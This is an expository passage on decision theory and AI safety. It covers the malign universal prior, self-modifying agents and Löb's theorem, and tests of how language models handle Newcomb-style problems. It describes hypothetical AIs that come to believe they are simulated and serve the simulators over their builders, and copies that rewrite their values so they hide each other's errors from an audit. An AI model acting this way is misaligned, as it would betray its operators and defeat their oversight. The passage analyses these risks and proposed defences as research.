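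Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, tried to estimate how short such a program could be, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Xu allowed about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern and 2 for reading off a cell, and rounded the total up to 16. The 8 bytes describe a pattern on a grid of only 64 cells, and it is a guess that so small a pattern could lead to intelligent life. Xu's full range was 10 to 1,000 bytes. Xu thought the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a million bytes, so describing a universe with intelligent inhabitants would take up very little of any program that explained those observations.

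### Is the AI making a mistake?

Some people have used the universal prior as a general theory of self-location, which would make the AI's conclusion correct. Wei Dai proposed this idea, called UDASSA, on a mailing list in the late 1990s. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption". Under UDASSA, an agent prefers short descriptions of both the world and its place in it. If it takes three fewer bits to pick out the Dublin copy than the Oslo copy, each copy should be 8/9 confident that it is in Dublin.

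UDASSA can handle a universe with infinitely many observers, where SIA gives no clear answer. Nearly all of those observers have very long descriptions and so get very little weight, which keeps the total finite. But it is hard to see why an agent should expect to be one copy rather than another just because that copy is easier to describe. It is also difficult to work out what UDASSA implies in a real case, because nobody knows which descriptions are shortest. Dai has since rejected it.

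Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, thinks the universal prior contains something like a mistake. A program that computes our universe has to use some bits to specify that the data come from a thinking machine's sensors, not from inside a star or a dust cloud. The simulators' program saves most of those bits, because simulators would only bother to influence minds that make decisions. But anything that makes predictions is already a thinking machine, so it shouldn't need a special explanation for being one. Wyeth compares the AI's reasoning to the argument "I think, therefore God exists".

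Wyeth was unsure whether this saving would outweigh the added complexity of describing a second universe. Dai had proposed a version that doesn't need the saving. In it, the other universe has the same laws as ours, and its inhabitants build a trillion physical reconstructions of our planet. If each is about as easy to pick out as the original, together they outweigh it by a trillion to one. The inhabitants could also abandon each reconstruction after interfering with it and start a new one that matches the real planet's history so far. An AI in the new one would remember every earlier false alarm, so the hundred errors Christiano mentioned would not prove that it was in the real world.

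Wyeth replies that a program needs extra bits to specify when an intervention happens. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments eventually become rare, and the AI should learn not to expect interference. But it could still be open to influence for many years, especially around important decisions.

### Could the inhabitants do it, and would they bother?

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* objects that the inhabitants can't know which part of their world the program reads. Suppose the program has 80 steps at which it might write a 0, a 1 or nothing. The inhabitants can discover the laws of their world, but nothing they observe depends on what the program writes. They would therefore have to guess among 3^80 possibilities, and greater intelligence would not improve their odds.

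Christiano replied that they could ignore most of those possibilities, because most rules would produce gibberish. They could also use many of the rest at once, by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or controlling the most energetic events in the universe. In his view, a program is much more likely to read one of these signals than to read an ordinary camera on Earth, which nobody designed to be easy to find. This is a good reply to the claim that they would do no better than chance, since they only have to do better than a camera. But they would never find out whether it had worked, which gives them less reason to try.

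Christiano thought the attempt could take few resources. If a civilization decided at random whether to make it, with a 1% chance of going ahead, its program would lose only about seven bits of weight, since 2^7 is slightly more than 100. The critic answered that a rational civilization would not choose its projects this way, and that Christiano's story depends mostly on a series of small allowances like this one.

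Xu adds that because the length of a program depends on the computer language, the inhabitants could concentrate on predictors whose language makes their own universe short to describe. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes contain such a predictor, and that one decision in a thousand is worth influencing, so ignoring everything else would be worth another 30 to 40 bits. Civilizations with opposite aims might cancel each other out, but Xu thinks that the simplest one could dominate, or that 100 of them could each make the attempt with a probability of 1%.

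The plan also requires a simple universe that produces intelligent life fairly early, has a lot of spare computing power, and contains people who care about universes they can never visit. Wyeth found no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guessed that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". That seems fair, because the argument depends on differences of perhaps 100 bits between programs that nobody can write down.

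### Learners that fall short of the ideal

The main objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) is that no computer can calculate the universal prior, since it covers every possible program, including those that never finish. The inhabitants couldn't calculate it either, so they could only study predictors that use a practical substitute. A practical predictor has to favour programs that run quickly, and a program that computes an entire universe before producing any output is extremely slow. The inhabitants might therefore influence the ideal prior, which nobody uses, but have almost no influence on the predictors people build.

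One reply was that the inhabitants would not need an exact simulation. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess whose advice it will trust without building a copy of the government. nostalgebraist answered that small errors could matter a great deal here, because the inhabitants would have to model predictors that were modelling them, and every level would add further approximations.

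In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy argues that the danger does not depend on running slow programs, because an AI can reason about other universes in general terms, as people do when they discuss this argument. She imagines a godlike being that wizards summon to save their world, and that wants to help whoever summoned it. The being can explain everything about that world except why it is the summoned being and not, for example, a milkmaid. It concludes that simulators are the best explanation and sets out to serve them. Kosoy thinks any powerful AI could reason like this if it preferred simple explanations and treated its own inputs as the thing to explain.

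*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) also makes the argument without the universal prior. In its example, people ask an honest superintelligent Oracle whether their President will be happier in ten years if they fight a neighbouring alien civilization or give in to its demands. All the ordinary evidence favours fighting. But if the Oracle thinks it is probably in a simulation whose makers want people to give in, it may honestly predict that the President will regret the war, because its forecast is about the simulated President rather than the real one.

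These versions avoid the objection about computing power, but they lose the precise factor of 2^100. An AI that concludes by general reasoning that it is in a simulation should also allow for errors in that reasoning. If it is only 50% confident that the argument is sound, the argument can't by itself make it much more than 50% confident in the conclusion, however extreme the odds it assigns. One commenter on Kosoy's review found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any reasoning of this kind.

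It is unclear how closely trained models resemble the ideal. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff's method to help explain deep learning, and contrasts the method with the established Bayesian view that no prior is universal. Switching to another universal computer changes the prior's probabilities by at most a constant factor, but that factor can be large enough to create or remove a 100-bit advantage. The choice of computer can matter even more for an agent that acts on its predictions. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that a bad choice can make AIXI, an idealized agent that uses the universal prior, misbehave drastically.

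A participant in the 2024 discussion thought the problem was irrelevant to current AI. In their view, the argument applies to an agent that has a separate component for calculating its most likely location and acts on the result without question. An AI based on a language model would be more likely to notice a suspicious conclusion and set it aside, as people do. This is plausible, but avoiding the failure would then depend on the AI's general good sense, because nothing in its design would rule the failure out.

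### Possible defences

Arbital recommends that AIs with limited tasks should not think about distant superintelligences at all, and that alarms should sound if they start. Christiano considered it futile to keep a sophisticated AI from an idea that people can come up with. The ban would work best in an AI whose task gives it no reason to think about other civilizations, but Matolcsi's Oracle needs to reason about aliens to do its job.

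Tying part of the goal to direct inputs is more promising. If an AI stops whenever a certain switch closes, no matter who closes it, its programmers can stop it whatever it believes about them. But the switch helps only if they use it in time. An AI whose whole goal was to receive certain inputs would still act on its predictions of those inputs, and a simulator who could change those predictions could lead it into an irreversible mistake.

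Another suggestion is to have the AI pause and consult people when its motives conflict, such as when serving "whoever summoned me" would mean betraying the wizards in the room. Kosoy replies that an AI that paused over every small conflict would never do anything. But if it ignored small conflicts and was almost certain it was in a simulation, it would give the wizards' interests so little weight that it would ignore this conflict too.

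Some participants in the discussion of Wyeth's post hoped that a better decision theory would let the agent refuse to give in to such simulators, as it might refuse to give in to a threat. Others objected that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that it couldn't tell beliefs planted by simulators from its other beliefs.

Under Kosoy's own proposal, infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent describes the universe from the outside and infers which computations are running there, including its own, rather than starting from its own inputs and looking for a program that produces them. It then needs no long bridge rule, so the simulators lose the advantage of having a short one. The agent also takes no responsibility for copies that someone starts partway through with ready-made memories, though a simulator could get around this by running the agent's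 whole history from its first input. Kosoy conjectures that two such agents in the same universe would come to agree about whether they were in a simulation, but had not proved this as of 2022.

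## Self-modification: what agents turn themselves into and whether they can trust it

An agent that can rewrite its own code might be able to fix many of the failures described so far, for example by replacing a decision rule that loses money with a better one. Some participants in the early discussions therefore saw no need to settle decision theory before building an AI. But the agent has to use its current rule to decide which rule is better, and it also needs some reason to trust the program that replaces it.

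### What a CDT agent turns itself into

Suppose a CDT agent that can rewrite itself learns at 7 a.m. that it will face Newcomb's problem at noon, with the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time. How it rewrites itself before noon depends on when the predictor scans its code.

If the predictor will scan the agent at 8 a.m., the agent's new code will cause her prediction. A successor that takes only the opaque box will win $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for one that takes both boxes. The agent therefore turns itself into a one-boxer, and would pay up to $979,000 to do so. *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* claims that problems of this kind are the norm, and that any sufficiently powerful CDT agent would soon rewrite itself to stop using CDT.

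If the predictor scanned the code at 6 a.m., the agent choosing a successor at 7 a.m. treats the contents of the opaque box as fixed. By the usual CDT argument, a two-boxing successor is then worth $1,000 more than a one-boxing one, so the agent builds the two-boxer and would even pay up to $1,000 to avoid becoming a one-boxer. But the predictor could work this out from the old code, so the opaque box is usually empty and the successor wins only $11,000 on average.

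Son-of-CDT is Arbital's name for the agent that a CDT agent writes when it expects to face Newcomb's problem. If the rewrite happens at 7 a.m., then on the usual account Son-of-CDT acts like a functional decision theorist towards predictions based on its code after 7 a.m., and like a CDT agent towards predictions based on earlier code. A second rewrite at 9 a.m. would not help with a prediction based on a 6 a.m. scan, because the scan would still be in the past.

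The same cut-off applies to copies. If the agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and its operator copies it at 8 a.m., both copies carry the new code, so they cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and receive $1,000,000 each. If the operator instead copies it at 6 a.m. and puts the copies in separate rooms, each treats the other's successor as fixed and builds a successor that defects, so they receive $1,000 each.

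Yudkowsky argued that a CDT agent would also pass on its weakness in bargaining. In the ultimatum game, an opponent that uses a logical decision theory might predictably refuse to leave the CDT agent more than one cent of the $10. The agent expects the opponent to treat any successor the agent builds the same way, so it builds one that accepts one cent, which then does the same when it builds its own successor.

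Michael Cohen replied that the opponent would need a way to tell which agents count as a CDT agent's descendants. Some human has presumably reasoned by CDT already, so nearly every later AI might count as a descendant. Another participant suggested that the successor could hide its history. These replies are fairly persuasive for bargaining with strangers, who may know nothing about an agent's origins, but they don't help with the 6 a.m. scan, because the predictor already has the old code.

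An EDT agent in the same position would build a one-boxer in both cases, since choosing that successor would be evidence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing at 6 a.m. So two agents with the same goal and the same power to rewrite themselves can end up with different decision rules. An agent that improves itself removes only what counts as a flaw under its current rule, and under CDT, taking both boxes after an early scan is correct. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) test a decision theory's rationality by whether it recommends replacing itself with a different one. A theory that does so is in some sense inconsistent, and CDT fails the test in Newcomb's problem.

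### Selfish values before and after copying

Copying can also change what an agent wants, even if its decision rule is flawless. Suppose an operator is about to copy a selfish agent so that one copy runs in Dublin and the other in Oslo. He will then pick one copy at random and let it choose between $100 for itself and $60 for each copy.

Before the copying, the agent thinks it is equally likely to find itself in either city. It expects $50 if the chosen copy keeps the money and $60 if the chosen copy shares, so it wants its copies to share. Afterwards, the Dublin copy learns that the operator has picked it. Its code hasn't changed, but "money for me" now means money for the Dublin copy, and $100 is more than $60, so it keeps everything.

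An agent that foresees this has a reason to remove its selfish values before it is copied. It could replace them with a goal such as maximizing the total money its copies receive, and it would pay up to $10 for the change. Once the copies exist, the Dublin copy would not want to become generous, because doing so would lose it $40. As with CDT, the agent is willing to change itself to cooperate with future copies, but not with copies that already exist.

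Wei Dai argues that most later agents may descend from ones that made this change. Copies with a shared goal don't need to guard against one another, so their makers gain more from copying and have a reason to do more of it. The argument applies only to agents that can edit their values and expect to be copied, and it gives them no reason to care about anyone except themselves and their copies.

Such a change could be unwelcome to designers. In the auditing example, two CDT copies reported each other's errors because each wanted a high score for itself. Suppose that before it was copied, the agent had rewritten itself to care about the copies' total score. If the other copy stays silent, the total is 2,000,000 points for silence and 1,001,000 for reporting. If the other copy reports, the total is 1,001,000 for silence and 2,000 for reporting. Silence gives the higher total either way, so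 even CDT copies would now hide each other's errors.

### Löb's theorem

An agent about to hand over control also wants to know that its successor will act well. It can't work out everything a more intelligent successor would do, so it has to rely on a more abstract argument. Soares and Fallenstein note that engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that verifying an AI general running a whole war would be harder. With so much at stake, they thought the agent might want something close to formal proof, which people already use for software such as autopilots.

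A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 prevents an agent that relies on formal proof from arguing that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons the same way, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too.

Let □P mean that a certain proof system can prove the statement P. To trust the system about P is to accept □P → P, or "if P is provable, then P is true". *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts Löb's theorem in these terms. If a proof system trusts itself about a statement, it can immediately prove that statement. In symbols,

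□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this system can prove that the Moon is made of cheese, then the Moon is made of cheese" can also prove that the Moon is made of cheese. A consistent system can therefore prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct only if it can already prove the statement. This is surprising because a system that will never prove that the Moon is made of cheese seems able to accept the conditional safely.

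The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose the system can prove □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then "if S is provable, then P" is provable too, because it is equivalent to S.
2. If S is provable, the system can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with step 1, it can prove P.
3. By assumption, if P is provable then P is true. So if S is provable, P is true.
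4. Step 3 is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S.
5. Since S is provable, step 3 gives P.

The steps require only that the system can combine things it has proved, recognize that it has proved them, and form sentences about itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason once an agent can reflect on its own reasoning. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rest on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

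### A program that rejects its own copy

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from 2025, uses a toy problem to show what this means for successors. Someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The designer wants the program to be good, meaning that it accepts chocolate and so does every program in any chain of accepted successors that starts with it. The designer therefore writes it to accept chocolate, and to accept a successor only if it finds a proof that the successor is good.

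Suppose someone offers this program an exact copy of itself. To approve the copy, it must prove that the copy would accept only good successors. The copy accepts any program it can prove is good, so the original must prove "if Y is provably good, then Y is good" for every program Y, including one that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, the system could then prove that this Y is good, which is plainly false. A consistent system can't do that, so the program never finds the proof it needs and rejects its own copy. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

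The simplest way around this problem is to let each agent use a stronger proof system than its successor. An agent can approve its successor if its own system includes the extra assumption that the successor's system is sound. But each generation's proof system must then be weaker than the last, so an agent that starts with ten such assumptions can approve a line of only ten successors. The method is therefore poorly suited to an agent trying to become more capable.

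In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed endless chains of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set strength. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) offers another solution, in which an agent reasons about which statements are "assertible" instead of which are true. The agent's formal system can affirm its own soundness in this sense, and so can its successor's. The weakness is that the agent may be able to prove a statement false without being able to prove that it isn't assertible. The paper also considers limiting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. A machine that may not rewrite its proof checker has less to verify, but it can never improve how it checks proofs.

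*Working through a small tiling result* requires less to be proved in advance. It redefines a good program as one that accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that are provably good in the same sense. To approve its copy, the program now has to prove "if Y is provably good, then Y is provably good", which is trivial. It no longer has to prove that its future proofs will be correct, only that there will be proofs. The designer still has to assume that the proof system is sound to be sure that every program in the chain accepts chocolate.

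The post credits the idea to a comment from 13 years earlier and calls the fix brittle. For example, the program still rejects a harmless candidate that accepts a successor if it can prove that a proof of the successor's goodness exists. To approve this candidate, the program would have to trust that whenever its system proves that a proof exists, one does. Löb's theorem rules out such trust.

A commenter on the post suggested settling for a high probability instead of a proof. Suppose the first handover has a 1% chance of going wrong, and each later one has half the chance of the one before. The chain then has at least a 98% chance of never failing, however long it gets. If every handover had a 1% chance of going wrong, a chain of 100 would have only about a 37% chance of surviving. So the risks have to shrink fast enough that their total stays small. The post's author replied by asking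 why anyone should trust the probabilities, since a system that estimates them badly could be very confident and wrong.

### Leaving the task to the next version

An agent can also trust its successors too easily, as the procrastination paradox shows. Suppose there is an endless series of agents, one for each day, and all of them want someone to press a button at some point, no matter when. Each agent trusts the reasoning of the next. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or leave it only because someone later is sure to press it. Either way the button gets pressed, so today's agent leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses it.

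*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that the problem can arise with probabilities as well as proofs. It uses a reflective oracle, an idealized device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent has to press the button only if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that some later agent will press it. If the oracle always answers 1, no agent has to press. These answers are consistent with each other, because the prediction that someone will press after one agent follows from the same prediction for the next agent. The oracle can therefore consistently predict that someone will press the button while also predicting, for each agent, that it won't.

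A reader objected that the reasoning is like a proof by induction without a first case, since each agent relies on the next and the chain never reaches an actual press. The paradox disappears if the series has a last agent, because that agent cannot pass the task on. It also disappears if there is any chance that an operator will shut the series down before a later agent presses the button. The probability of a later press is then below 1, so today's agent presses the button.

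Real agents should therefore be safe from the exact paradox. It still matters for methods of building trust, because an agent that trusts its successors in this way can come to believe something false about them. Designers could also make agents care less about results the later they come. A button that nobody ever presses would then be worth nothing, so an agent would have a reason to press it now. But it is unclear whether designers should want this. The post's author asked whether a wonderful civilization that lasts for some fixed time and then dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely.

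Casper gives a version that involves no successors. An agent owns a store of value that doubles every day but costs a fixed amount to maintain. If the store starts at $1 and costs 10 cents a day, cashing it in tomorrow is always better than cashing it in today. An agent that plans for an infinite future therefore pays 10 cents a day forever and never cashes it in.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

An agent that acts on proofs about itself can also fail in a single decision. The agent in the five-and-ten problem takes $5 instead of an available $10 because of Löb's theorem. *Embedded Agency* gives the agent's program, which spends a long time looking for a proof of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one in which x is larger than y, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

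Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof, see that 5 is more than 0, and take the $5. The first half of P is then true because the agent gets $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

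More thinking doesn't fix the mistake, because the agent's choice makes the statement true. Rewriting the program to look for any proof about the two payoffs and take the better option also helps only a little. If the agent tries short proofs first, it will soon find the genuine one and take the $10. But a more complicated world makes the genuine proof longer without lengthening the spurious one by much, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

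The proposed repair is an odd rule that makes the agent do something else if it becomes too sure of what it will do. In this case, if it ever proves that it won't take the $10, it takes the $10. This rules out the spurious proof, as long as the agent's proof system is consistent. The agent can easily prove that taking the $10 would get it $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 would get it $0, the two results together would prove that it won't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so its system would have proved something false.

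The rule stops the agent from knowing its own choice too early, but the agent can still be wrong about the alternatives. The would-be security guard followed a rule of this kind and learned from a rare theft that stealing is profitable. Casper describes a dilemma for such agents. If they act on proofs about themselves, they risk being misled by spurious ones, but if they defy those proofs, they run into trouble in a puzzle called the troll bridge.

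In the puzzle, a troll blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it while using an inconsistent proof system, and otherwise does nothing. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to disaster. It would then cross only to defy a proof that it would not cross. In that case its system would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to disaster, crossing does lead to disaster. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to disaster. So it doesn't cross, even though its system is consistent and it could have crossed safely.

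People don't have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, but they still see that $5 is less than $10. *Embedded Agency* concludes that human decision-making includes something researchers have not yet formalized.

### Trust without proof

Soares and Fallenstein said that many of the same obstacles had carried over to early attempts to combine logic with probability, in reply to the concern that these results come from an unrealistic reliance on formal logic. But Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem itself does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues start from this and try to show when an agent that maximizes expected utility can trust its later selves.

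Under one definition, an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A property "tiles" if an agent that has it never wants to remove it, like a tile that repeats across a floor. By the same definition of trust, a person trusts an AI if they wouldn't wish it to act otherwise, and an AI trusts people if it has no wish to interfere when they decide to shut it down.

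Their theorems are about two versions of UDT. The first chooses its response to each observation separately, and the second chooses its whole policy at once. The difference matters when the agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, and then asks again. The agent always knows which of the two requests it is answering. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent using the first version presses red if it thinks its other self has less than a 1/3 chance of pressing green. It would do better to rewrite itself to use the second version.

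The second version never has a reason to rewrite itself, as long as results depend only on how the agent behaves and not on how its code is written. For any plan that includes a rewrite, another plan produces the same behavior without one and is worth just as much. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles the whole policy at the start. No later self has to work anything out, so the question of whether to trust one never arises.

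The first version is more realistic, because each self makes its own decision and earlier selves know only the rule it will use. Demski and colleagues prove that this version also has no reason to rewrite itself, but only under strong assumptions. Each rewrite can change just one response, the agent must expect its separate choices to fit together, and it must value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

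*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a follow-up to this work, relaxes that assumption. If the agent undervalues its later choice by at most a certain amount, rewriting itself can look better than staying the same by at most that amount. An agent that might undervalue its later choice by $5 could rewrite itself for an apparent gain of $4. The agent becomes stable only if its errors shrink towards zero as it learns, for every response that a rewrite might change.

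Even a perfect result of this kind would preserve an agent's faults along with its strengths. For example, an updateless agent with a bad prior would not choose to replace it. Demski and colleagues point out a related problem: if an agent needs time to think, its earliest beliefs may be almost arbitrary, so it is questionable whether it should do whatever it would have committed to at that stage. They suggest that the agent should act as if it had updated on its later thinking unless it has a good reason not to, but they have not yet worked out how to build such an agent.

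### From provers to trained systems

One kind of safety plan requires an AI to prove formally that its successor is safe. The results about provers show that no AI, however intelligent, can do this in the obvious way if the successor will use the same proof system to approve its own successors.

These results are a much weaker guide to what a trained neural network will do. A language model doesn't wait for a proof before acting, so Löb's theorem doesn't imply that it would reject a copy of itself or take $5 instead of $10. Demski and Garrabrant never expected real machines to fail this way. An AI might also improve enormously while the algorithm that trains it stays fixed, in which case nobody has to verify a new way of reasoning at each step.

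The best argument for caring about proof anyway is that small risks add up. Suppose an AI makes a billion changes to itself, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals. The chance that at least one does is about 63%. Ordinary judgement is rarely reliable to one part in a billion. But this argument assumes that errors are independent and that nobody can correct them later. An AI that makes a few large changes and tests each one is in a much better position.

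Current self-modifying systems rely on testing. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an ideal program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, studies coding agents that edit their own code without such a proof. These systems grow a family tree of modified agents, usually by building on the agents that score highest on a software engineering benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's score poorly predicts how much its descendants will improve. To find a better predictor, they turned to the clade, biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

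Their experiments count against the assumption that an agent that does well today will produce successors that do well. They measured coding skill, so they are not evidence that an agent's goals or decision rule drift as it edits itself. A developer who tests only the current version could miss a fault that appears several rewrites later, and Son-of-CDT would pass any test in which the predictor scans the code after the rewrite.

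## Which decision theories trained models follow

A language model's decision-making comes from training, rather than from a rule that someone programmed. The model learns from a huge amount of text, including arguments for CDT, EDT and their rivals, and further training then shapes how it answers. It may therefore follow different decision rules in different settings, or no consistent rule at all. To find out, researchers have to distinguish how well a model reasons about decision theory, which theory it endorses, and what it chooses. For example, a model might correctly identify what CDT recommends, describe CDT as mistaken, and still make the choice CDT recommends by defecting against its own copy.

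### What models can work out

The main test is DTBench, the Decision Theory Benchmark, from a team at the AI safety group Redwood Research. It has 537 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 are about the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions, and a second expert checked the answers.

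*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the 407 factual questions about decision theory, compared with the 40% expected from random guessing. If a model that accurate chooses badly in a game against its copy, the cause is probably not ignorance of what the theories recommend.

### What models say they prefer

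When Oesterheld and colleagues published the questions in 2024, they found that the models that best understood decision theory were also the most likely to favor EDT over CDT. To check whether all models lean towards EDT equally and stronger ones just make fewer mistakes in applying it, the researchers grouped questions about the same scenario. After they controlled for how well a model understood a scenario, its overall score still helped predict its attitude in that scenario.

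Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reproduced the result on the company's recent models. It also found that understanding and agreement with EDT both rose when a model used more computation to answer. In a separate analysis, the benchmark's creators found a correlation of 0.97 between understanding and agreement across Anthropic's models, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was 0.55 across OpenAI's models and 0.8 across all companies.

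The cause is unknown. Among Anthropic's flagship models, agreement with EDT correlated just as closely with release date, so anything else that changed steadily from one model to the next could also explain it. One suggestion is that newer models learn from more text written or influenced by LessWrong users, who favoured one-boxing by about nine to one in a 2013 survey. Another is that better reasoners see what is wrong with CDT. Stated preferences also depend on how the question is worded. In one informal test, Fable took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way and one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

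Models that appear to lean towards EDT may instead be following functional decision theory (FDT). DTBench scores attitudes only as agreeing with EDT or CDT, and on most of its questions FDT gives the same answer as EDT. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT in ten.

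One of the 12 was a puzzle called XOR blackmail, in which a scandal would cost an agent $150 million. A perfect predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though paying does not prevent one. If the chance of a scandal is 10%, an agent with a policy of paying loses $105 million on average, since it pays $100 million whenever there is no scandal and loses $150 million when there is one. An agent with a policy of refusing loses only $15 million on average.

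Mythos 5 refused to pay, as FDT and CDT recommend. However, it recognised the puzzle, recalled that the paper introducing it argues for refusing, and noted that the expected answer was no. It may have been repeating a published answer instead of applying a rule of its own. Anthropic had no expert labels for what FDT recommends on each question, so the counts rely on the model's own account of the theory.

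FDT explains the answers of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, less well. The benchmark's creators examined 17 questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. They thought FDT and EDT gave the same answer to 13 of these, so following FDT could not explain those disagreements. They had set aside some other questions that mix decision theory with other issues. In one, an AI assistant notices that a programmer's training method will make an agent follow CDT more than EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn her. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT could easily give it too.

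When asked openly which decision theory is correct, both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose FDT in all 100 samples. Developers do not consistently test their models on decision theory. The contents pages of Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) list no section on it.

### Answers to the famous puzzles

In early 2026 a LessWrong user posed Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty to four American models (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three Chinese ones (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). All seven chose one box and gave heads a probability of 1/3. Professional philosophers are much more divided, and in surveys more of them choose two boxes than one.

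The user then cut the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box now yields about $991 on average and taking both yields about $1,010, so even an EDT agent should take both. One box is better only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes. Grok calculated roughly the same averages but still took one box, perhaps because it was repeating the usual answer to a well-known puzzle. The user thought Grok might be acting on principle, but EDT's principle is to choose the option with the higher average payoff, which here is taking both boxes.

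In the smoking lesion problem, Qwen declined to give a personal answer and the other six models chose to smoke, though Kimi had little confidence in its choice. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking. So does EDT, according to some of its defenders, who say that noticing the craving already reveals the lesion. The answers therefore don't distinguish between the two theories.

The user welcomed the results as a sign that models reason cooperatively, but they don't show whether the models are exploitable, because nobody asked the models to bet. A thirder who uses EDT falls for Briggs's Dutch book, while one who plans ahead as UDT recommends does not.

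The user acknowledged that this was a small exploration. It used only a few prompts, the word "personal" may have influenced the answers, and the models' stated confidence varied between runs. The user was logged into their own account for two of the models, although anonymous runs gave about the same results. The puzzles and the arguments about them are also widely available online, so a model can give a standard answer without reasoning through the puzzle. Arguments can also change a model's answer. After reading a series of posts in favour of double halfing and discussing it further, Claude sometimes adopted that view with 55% confidence.

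### What models do when the other player is similar

Games give better evidence of what models do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

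| Model | Response to rising similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defect at 0%, and always cooperate from somewhere between 60% and 80% upwards |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defects, even at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates most at 80% similarity, in seven answers out of ten, then falls back to none |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

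GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason like a CDT agent, treating the other player's choice as separate from its own. The models that switched often treated the similarity score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Suppose a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. The models usually assumed that a player who doesn't match your choice defects whatever you do, in which case cooperating has the higher expected score once similarity is above 50%. A few answers assumed instead that such a player does the opposite of what you do. Cooperating is then better only above 75%, because defecting would sometimes gain you two points from a player who cooperates.

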